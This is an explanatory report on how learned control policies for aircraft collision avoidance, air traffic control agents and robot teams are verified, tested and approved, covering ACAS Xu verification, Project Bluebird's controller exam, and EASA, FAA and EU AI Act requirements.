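ACAS X gets its advice from a table that a computer calculates by optimisation. The designers assign a large penalty to a collision and a small one to an alert. The program works backward from possible collisions to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. If the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 10 for an alert, for example, an alert is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a collision by more than 0.1 percentage points.

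ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, recommends turns. Its table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified aircraft electronics, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. There is one for each combination of five previous recommendations and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

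Each network receives the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. The networks learned by imitation rather than trial and error, and each one advises a single aircraft.

Tests cannot cover every possible distance and angle, so a network may give bad advice for an untested input. Engineers use formal verification to try to prove that a property holds for every input in a given range.

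The ACAS Xu networks are made of units that output the larger of their input and zero. Once the set of units that output zero is fixed, the rest is simple linear arithmetic. But each network has 300 units, so there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) patterns to consider.

Verifiers therefore calculate ranges of possible values. For example, a tiny network might take an input x between −1 and 1 and add the outputs of two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so the sum must be between 0 and 2. That range is too wide to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. If the verifier considers positive and negative inputs separately, one of the units is always zero in each case, so the sum is at most 1, which proves that it never exceeds 1.5.

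The number of splits can grow exponentially in the worst case (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*). Approximate methods can be much faster. In one of the survey's comparisons, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all the inputs that led to unsafe outputs, while a sampling method found about 90% of them in 0.3 seconds.

### Which properties researchers proved

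*Reluplex* introduced a verifier that avoids most of the splitting, and tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. These are some of the results:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the right side of a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
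| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network recommends a turn (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network recommends a strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested |
| With large vertical separation, the network never recommends a strong turn | Timed out |
| With large vertical separation after a weak left turn, the network recommends another one or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested |

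The 35 networks that broke the second rule turned out to be acceptable because they are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. The last failure was a real mismatch with the table, which the researchers planned to fix by retraining. The proofs of the first property took about 110 hours of computing. The verifier also used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs are not fully guaranteed to be correct.

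Each of the ten properties covers only one decision at a time. For example, a network that alternated between strong left and strong right turns every second would satisfy the rule about an intruder directly ahead, but the aircraft would keep flying almost straight toward the intruder.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole flights. They worked backward from near mid-air collisions, one second at a time, to see whether aircraft that started more than 10 nautical miles apart could reach them. To limit the number of cases, they first rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings. When the rounded system failed, they rounded more finely until they found near mid-air collisions with the original networks too.

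Bak and Tran made favourable assumptions: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every recommendation immediately, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. They could prove the rounded system safe when they set stricter limits on the speed of the aircraft using the networks. Their result concerns an early prototype, but it shows that a network can pass many individual checks and still steer an aircraft into a collision.

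### Why several networks are harder to verify

If two aircraft each use a 300-unit network, a proof covering ten decisions by each aircraft has to account for 20 uses of a network, or 6,000 units, and every way the aircraft could move between decisions.

Checking each agent separately is much easier than checking the whole team together, but it can miss team failures. Even if a verifier proves that each of two robots never moves into an occupied cell, both can still move into the same empty cell at the same moment. According to Marzari and colleagues, it is an open question under what conditions separate checks guarantee that a team is safe.

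Memory also makes verification harder, because an agent may react differently to the same observation depending on what it saw earlier. The verifier has to determine which memory states can occur, or it may report failures that could never happen. Attention networks, which several of the aircraft studies use, don't break down into simple linear pieces, so many existing tools handle them poorly.

### The newest multiagent results

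Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, studied teams of three, five or seven simulated drones that look for targets on a 20-by-20 grid and exchange learned messages. They verified the teams as follows:

1. They trained a decision tree, a branching list of yes-or-no questions, to copy each drone's network. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time.
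2. They translated the trees into a form that PRISM, a program for checking probabilities, can analyse.
3. PRISM calculated the chance of a collision for each pair of drones, using recorded flights to model how the others behave.
4. They added up these chances, which gives an upper limit for the whole team if the figure for each pair is correct.

With five drones, the chance of a collision in a 200-step run was 0.3%, below the study's limit of 1%, and verification took 52 minutes. With seven drones, the chance was 0.41% and verification took nearly four hours. The original networks for five drones had a collision rate of 0.2% in 10,000 simulated runs, so the trees gave a good estimate of the networks' collision risk.

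But this isn't a proof about the networks. The study's formula for the worst effect of copying errors gives a collision probability of more than 4, which is meaningless because probabilities can't exceed 1. The practical evidence that the result carries over to the networks therefore comes from the 10,000 simulations.

Farooq and Iqbal also estimate that errors in the pair calculations could add as much as 1.68 percentage points with seven drones. They say the total would still be well below the 1% limit, but 0.41% + 1.68% is 2.09%. Even 0.3% per run is far above aviation's targets. If a run represented an hour of flight, there would be a collision about every 333 hours.

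*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) presents a program that estimates how often an agent with memory acts wrongly. The program trains a classifier to recognise which memories the agent could really have in a given situation, then samples those memories and counts the errors. In a small navigation task, the measured error rate was 1.4% with the classifier and 24% without it, because most memories sampled at random were impossible.

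They also tested two agents that had to push a box together. When in front of the box, the agents failed to push in about 1.2% of possible memories on a small grid and 1.7% on a larger one. The margins of error were about 2 percentage points, at 99% confidence. The program checks the agents separately and reports the higher failure rate. If each agent fails in 1.7% of cases and the failures never coincide, the pair fails in 3.4%.

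This method cannot, in practice, show that failures are very rare. Its formula requires about 2.6 trillion samples for a margin of one in a million. If none of the samples contained an error, a calculation like the 3/N rule would need only about 4.6 million. But the classifier was wrong in up to 0.8% of cases in the box task, and its errors add directly to the margin.

Another approach is to prove safety for small neighbourhoods of agents and reuse the proofs wherever the same arrangement occurs. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) do this for robot teams and lines of vehicles in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, using certificates similar to control barrier functions. In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025), reuse cut verification time from 236 seconds to 61 when researchers added vehicles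 to an existing line.

### An air traffic control exam for machines

Proofs require a precise definition of safety, but much of what makes a good air traffic controller is hard to write as a formula. Project Bluebird therefore had instructors examine its agents much as they examine trainees. The project published the results in January 2026 in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues).

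New controllers at NATS start with a five-month course. It includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, in which students give spoken instructions to people playing the pilots. In a year of workshops with controllers and instructors, the researchers adapted the course for machines. They kept four of its six areas of competence:

- Safety: keeping aircraft at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart, and making sure they stay apart.
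- Controlling: giving effective instructions that suit the aircraft and the airspace.
- Planning: anticipating future traffic and preparing for it.
- Coordination: handing aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and altitude.

They left out communication and human factors, such as how a student copes with mistakes. The agents send their instructions directly to the simulator.

The exercises run in BluebirdDT, the project's digital twin. To check it, the researchers replayed instructions that human trainees had given on the college's simulators and compared the aircraft's paths in the two systems. In the three exam exercises, the average error was 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and 10 to 37 feet vertically. Between 92% and 100% of aircraft stayed within the acceptable limits of 2.5 miles and 500 feet, and the researchers checked the others by hand. BluebirdDT therefore matches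 the college's simulators well, but this check did not compare it with real aircraft.

The agents could practise on the training exercises but did not see the exam exercises in advance. In the exam, an instructor watched three half-hour runs, graded each competence on a four-point scale and wrote a report. A separate certified assessor then used the reports to decide whether each competence was satisfactory. An agent had to be satisfactory in all four competences to pass.

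The researchers also tested whether instructors agree. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), which is far better than chance but still leaves room for disagreement. They graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees.

Two agents took the exam. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimiser to adjust the aircraft's planned routes and altitudes. Neither was trained by reinforcement learning. Hawk took the exam again after its developers had revised it using the assessors' comments:

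| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Both agents failed on safety even though the assessors recorded no loss of separation. The course teaches controllers to give instructions that stay safe even if no further instruction gets through. Suppose aircraft A is at 30,000 feet and has to climb to 34,000, while B is crossing its path at 32,000. A careful controller first clears A only to 31,000 feet. If the radio then fails, A levels off safely below B. An agent might instead clear A to 34,000 and plan to turn B two minutes later. It may never lose separation in the exam, but keeping the aircraft apart depends on the second instruction getting through. In one set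 of comments on Hawk, the assessor noted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction.

### What passing would show

A pass would show that experts find the agent's methods sound in the situations they watched. That is much more informative than a success rate, because instructors can spot a dangerous plan even when nothing goes wrong. Learned agents could also take the test, and the researchers plan to give it to other agents, including Mallard.

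But passing would provide little evidence about rare failures. By the 3/N rule, 90 minutes without a loss of separation is compatible with up to two losses an hour. Examiners accept such a short test for people partly because they know how people think. A student who handles three difficult exercises well will probably also handle a slightly different one, whereas a neural network might fail because of a change too small for a human to notice. The student also has to complete more training before working alone.

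A machine that fails the test isn't necessarily dangerous, either. Falcon lost marks for controlling partly because its efficient routes differed from the techniques that students learn. But a familiar style is safer if a human controller may have to take over.

### Testing robot teams

Robot teams usually don't need to meet aviation's targets. Suppose a rover mission includes 100 hours of driving and the rover's owner accepts a 10% chance of a serious failure. A rate of about one failure in 1,000 hours is then low enough, and demonstrating it takes about 3,000 failure-free hours. That is still a lot of outdoor testing, so developers need to combine different kinds of evidence.

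Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see how the team responds, as CADRE's developers did. Like an encounter model, it saves time by starting with the rare event. Suppose the radio link fails once every 100 hours, and the team handles 300 injected failures correctly. The chance of mishandling one is then below about 1%, so this fault should cause an accident less than once in 10,000 hours. Waiting for 300 failures in normal operation would take about 30,000 hours.

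Testing is difficult because faults can combine. With four robots, five types of fault and 20 possible moments, there are 400 single faults to test but 79,800 pairs. Adaptive stress testing could help find the pairs most likely to cause trouble.

Staged hardware tests check whether the simulator was right. A developer might start with one robot in a laboratory, then run the team there, then move outdoors, and finally let the robots work near people. At each stage, the developer should predict quantities such as stopping distance and radio range before measuring them. If a robot needs 2 metres to stop and the simulator predicted 1, all the simulated collision rates are in doubt. These tests can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, but they provide few hours of operating data. Four robots working eight hours a day for 20 days provide 640 robot-hours, which is only enough to demonstrate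 a rate of no more than about one failure in 213 hours.

Standard tests can be used to compare robots from different manufacturers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has led the development of such tests for response robots, and the standards body ASTM International publishes them. Robots repeatedly climb stairs, cross fields of uneven wooden blocks or identify objects with their cameras. If a robot succeeds 30 times in a row, its failure rate on that task is below about 10%, at 95% confidence.

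These tests mostly assess one robot at a time, often under remote control. A team whose robots all pass them could still get stuck when two robots meet in a corridor. A standard test for teams could send robots through a narrow passage from both ends, with the radio cutting out at random, and include robots that had not trained together.

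## What do regulators and mission owners require before deployment?

Even when a system tests well, someone has to accept the remaining risk before it can be used. Who that is depends largely on who could get hurt. In aviation, a regulator decides on behalf of passengers and people on the ground. A space agency decides about its own rovers, and a rescue service decides about the robots it buys.

Aviation authorities were still writing their rules for machine learning in late 2026, but their existing safety rules apply in the meantime. In the EU, for example, an air traffic service provider must assess the safety of any change to its systems, whether or not the change involves AI.

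### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation rules. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) divides AI into four levels:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision.
- Level 1 helps people to get information, analyse it or make decisions.
- Level 2 makes decisions or acts automatically while people oversee it.
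- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

Software that suggests instructions to a controller is Level 1. Learned policies that steer aircraft by themselves would be Level 2 if a controller oversees them and Level 3 if not.

EASA publishes concept papers to show applicants what it is likely to ask for, then develops rules. Issue 02 of the concept paper, from March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, and took comments until 12 August. EASA does not mention teams of learned agents in its announcement of the draft.

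Concept papers are not binding in general, but EASA can impose their requirements on a particular product through a special condition, an extra requirement for a feature that existing rules don't cover. EASA was already doing this in 2023. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to go to a system that warns pilots about overrunning a runway, and then to traffic detection. Both are much simpler uses than a team of aircraft that adjust to each other.

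In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). According to Unmanned Airspace, they cover Levels 1 and 2 and apply to supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in examples without known answers. Reinforcement learning is to follow. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 that would add the specifications to the rules for each part of aviation.

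Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* notes that air traffic systems are in scope. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists conflict resolution and flow management among the possible uses. A learned adviser would also have to meet the separate specifications for air traffic ground equipment, which EASA proposed updating in December 2025.

### A standard that leaves out reinforcement learning

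The standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the US are jointly writing ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for machine learning in aviation. An industry standard isn't law, but regulators can accept it as a way of complying with the law.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the seventh draft of a standard that covers both aircraft and air traffic systems. The first issue allows only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. Engineers grade aircraft functions from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The first issue applies only up to level C and the equivalent levels for air traffic systems. Reinforcement learning would come in a second issue.

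The standard is also late. Its target was June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, but the working group lists no report on teams of agents.

A developer might try to get around the restriction by training a policy through trial and error, then training a second network to copy it. The second network would have learned only from examples with known answers, like the networks that imitate the ACAS Xu table. But the developer would still have to show that the answers were right, and they would come from another neural network rather than a table that engineers could inspect, like ACAS Xu's.

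### The United States and the United Kingdom

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and plans but no binding requirements. It distinguishes "learned" AI, whose training is finished, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The test results for a system that keeps learning soon become outdated. The roadmap does not provide a way to approve a team of learned agents.

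The FAA both runs and regulates air traffic control in the US, including a system like SMART, though a separate office within the agency oversees safety. This dual role makes it especially important to publish the criteria for expanding such a system, as lawmakers asked the FAA to do for SMART.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has published general principles for AI, including safety, transparency and accountability. The principles apply across aviation, but are not binding and do not specify how much evidence a reinforcement learning system would need.

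The UK's requirements for training human controllers are much more specific. Project Bluebird's exam for machines started from 39 objectives, all traceable to CAA requirements, that trainees must meet in practical exercises. The exam has no legal force, but Carvell and colleagues plan to talk to the regulator about a more formal framework.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start at different times. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start dates of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

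These dates don't settle when a learned separation adviser would have to comply, because the Act reaches aviation mainly through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. When the EU adopts detailed aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account. The process works like this:

1. The Act sets general requirements, such as risk management, good data and human oversight.
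2. EASA turns them into specifications for aviation, which it proposed in NPA 2025-07.
3. EASA's second proposal connects the specifications to the rules for particular parts of aviation.
4. The requirements become binding once the EU adopts those rules.

EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* describes the task behind these proposals. Until the process is complete, applicants have to work with existing aviation law, any special conditions and the draft guidance.

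### Demands that fit a team poorly

EASA suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants about a system's operating conditions, training data, performance, explanations, monitoring and human role. However, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA does not specify which tools or processes developers should use to meet its objectives.

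Developers usually present their answers as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for writing such arguments to reinforcement learning. Its worked example is a single wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. A team is harder to assess because its behaviour depends on how the agents react to each other.

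The operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a single aircraft, this might mean certain altitudes, weather and traffic densities. For a team, the domain also has to include the other agents. If ten aircraft can each use one of four companies' policies, there are 286 possible mixes of policies. When one company updates its policy, 220 of those mixes change.

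Traceable data are also harder to provide. In supervised learning, the developer can show an assessor the training examples. A reinforcement learning agent generates its own experience, so the developer has to keep the exact simulator, the reward and the random numbers used in training. In a team, each agent's experience also depends on what the others had learned by then, so nobody can reconstruct the training from the finished policies alone.

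A more basic problem with performance limits is that a system can become unsafe without any part failing. Engineers often divide a system's permitted failure rate among its parts. If a system has ten parts and may fail once in 100,000 hours, each part may fail about once in a million hours. This method misses the risk that two aircraft lose separation because both give way.

Even one policy is difficult to explain. In Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, the choice of explanation method is still under investigation. One candidate is policy entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible actions. A policy that gives a left turn 99% and a right turn 1% has an entropy of 0.08 bits, while one that gives each 50% has an entropy of 1 bit. High entropy could warn a controller that the policy has no clear preference,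 but a policy with low entropy can still favor a bad action. In a team, the controller may also need to know what the advice assumes the other aircraft will do.

Monitoring individual agents can miss a problem in the team. Suppose each of 20 aircraft starts making one extra speed change an hour. That may be too small an increase to trigger an alarm for any one aircraft, but the sector now has 20 extra speed changes an hour, perhaps because the aircraft keep reacting to each other.

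Finally, someone must have the authority and the time to intervene. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough." Project Bluebird's learned policy gave about 81 instructions in half an hour for two aircraft. A controller who needed ten seconds to check each one would spend 13.5 minutes of that half hour checking.

The draft standard could help with some of these problems because it allows a developer to group several models into one "machine learning constituent" and assess them as a single entity. If all the agents run on one ground computer, one company could be responsible for the whole group. This is much harder when the agents are on aircraft from competing companies, because no single applicant controls them all.

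### Space missions and rescue robots

A space agency can accept risks to its own hardware that an aviation regulator could never accept for passengers. NASA sorts its payloads into four risk classes, A to D, and tolerates the most risk in class D.

Suppose a planned rover team would map 60% of an area, with a 2% chance of losing all the results. A learned team would map 80%, with a 6% chance of losing all the results. On average, the planned team would deliver 58.8% of the map and the learned team 75.2%, so the agency running the mission could reasonably choose the learned team. An aviation regulator, however, could not accept three times as many fatal crashes in exchange for shorter flights.

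The agency still has to protect other people's property. CADRE's rovers will travel on a commercial lander, for example, so they must not damage it or disrupt its radio links. Developers also have to convince mission managers that a new method is worth the risk.

Coordination in rescue robot teams usually has no equivalent of an aircraft certificate. General product safety laws apply, and drones need permission to fly, but the buyer largely decides what evidence to ask for. A fire service could require the standard tests for individual robots and add its own test of the whole team.

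At the scene, the incident commander decides whether to use the robots. The commander might send them into a section that is too dangerous for rescuers but keep them out of a corridor that people need to escape. To decide this, the commander has to know what the robots do when they lose contact and how to stop them. If an emergency stop switches off a robot that relays messages, the robots beyond it also lose contact.

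### A sample approval path for a separation adviser

Consider a team of learned agents, one for each aircraft in a single en-route sector. They all run on one ground computer, which suggests one instruction at a time to the controller. A separate conventional program checks each suggestion for conflicts before the controller sees it. The controller then decides whether to radio the instruction to the pilot.

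The following path is an illustration, not an official procedure. The air traffic provider and the regulator would have to agree on the actual limits before testing began, so that nobody could relax them after seeing the results.

| Stage | Who sees the suggestions | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline replay | Developers and assessors | Any suggestion would lead to a loss of separation, or would become unsafe if the next instruction did not get through |
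| 2. Simulator trial | Controllers in a simulator | Controllers miss more than 5% of deliberately planted errors, or notice conflicts later than they do without the adviser |
| 3. Shadow operation | Reviewers, but not the controller on duty | Any suggestion is unsafe, or the adviser keeps making suggestions when data are missing or traffic is outside its approved conditions |
| 4. Limited advice | The controller on duty | A loss of separation follows an accepted suggestion, or the checking program rejects more than 1 in 1,000 suggestions |

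In the first stage, the agents receive a year of recorded traffic. The assessors count errors before the checking program can remove them, because a good checker could hide a bad policy. If the agents make 30 suggestions an hour for 16 hours a day, they produce 175,200 suggestions in the year. If none is unsafe, and the suggestions are similar to independent trials, the assessors can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 58,400 are unsafe. That could still mean one unsafe suggestion about every 1,950 hours of operation.

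Replay is also limited because the recorded aircraft followed a human controller's instructions. Once the agents suggest different ones, the recording no longer shows what would have happened. A simulator has to take over from that point, and its errors affect the result.

The second stage tests whether controllers notice bad advice. If they catch 95% of errors, the limit from the first stage falls to one unnoticed error in about 39,000 hours, even without the checking program. But controllers who know they are being tested may be more alert than after months of good advice. The provider should therefore repeat this test in regular simulator sessions after the adviser enters service.

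In shadow operation, the adviser works with live data, but its suggestions have no effect on traffic. EASA's draft Issue 03 allows for gathering experience this way, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the draft's opening chapters. Shadow operation can expose delayed radar data or unusual weather that the simulator left out, but it can't properly test a plan with several steps. If the agents suggest slowing one aircraft and then turning another, but the controller solves the conflict by having one climb, the second step is never tested.

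The fourth stage should start in quiet hours, with a second controller watching and suggestions only for conflicts several minutes away. The shift supervisor should be able to switch the adviser off immediately without anyone else's approval. If controllers accept nearly every suggestion within a second or two, the provider should investigate, because the controllers are probably no longer checking them. EASA says that AI tools used by aviation organisations may not need their own approval if someone fully and independently verifies their output, but a quick glance from a busy controller would hardly meet that condition.

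The provider should not raise the sector's capacity during this stage. Suppose a controller can safely handle 10 aircraft alone, and the provider allows 12 because the adviser is helping. If the adviser then fails, the controller has two more aircraft than they can safely handle.

Any retrained version should go back to the first stage, even if the developer changed only one agent, because the other agents may react to it differently.
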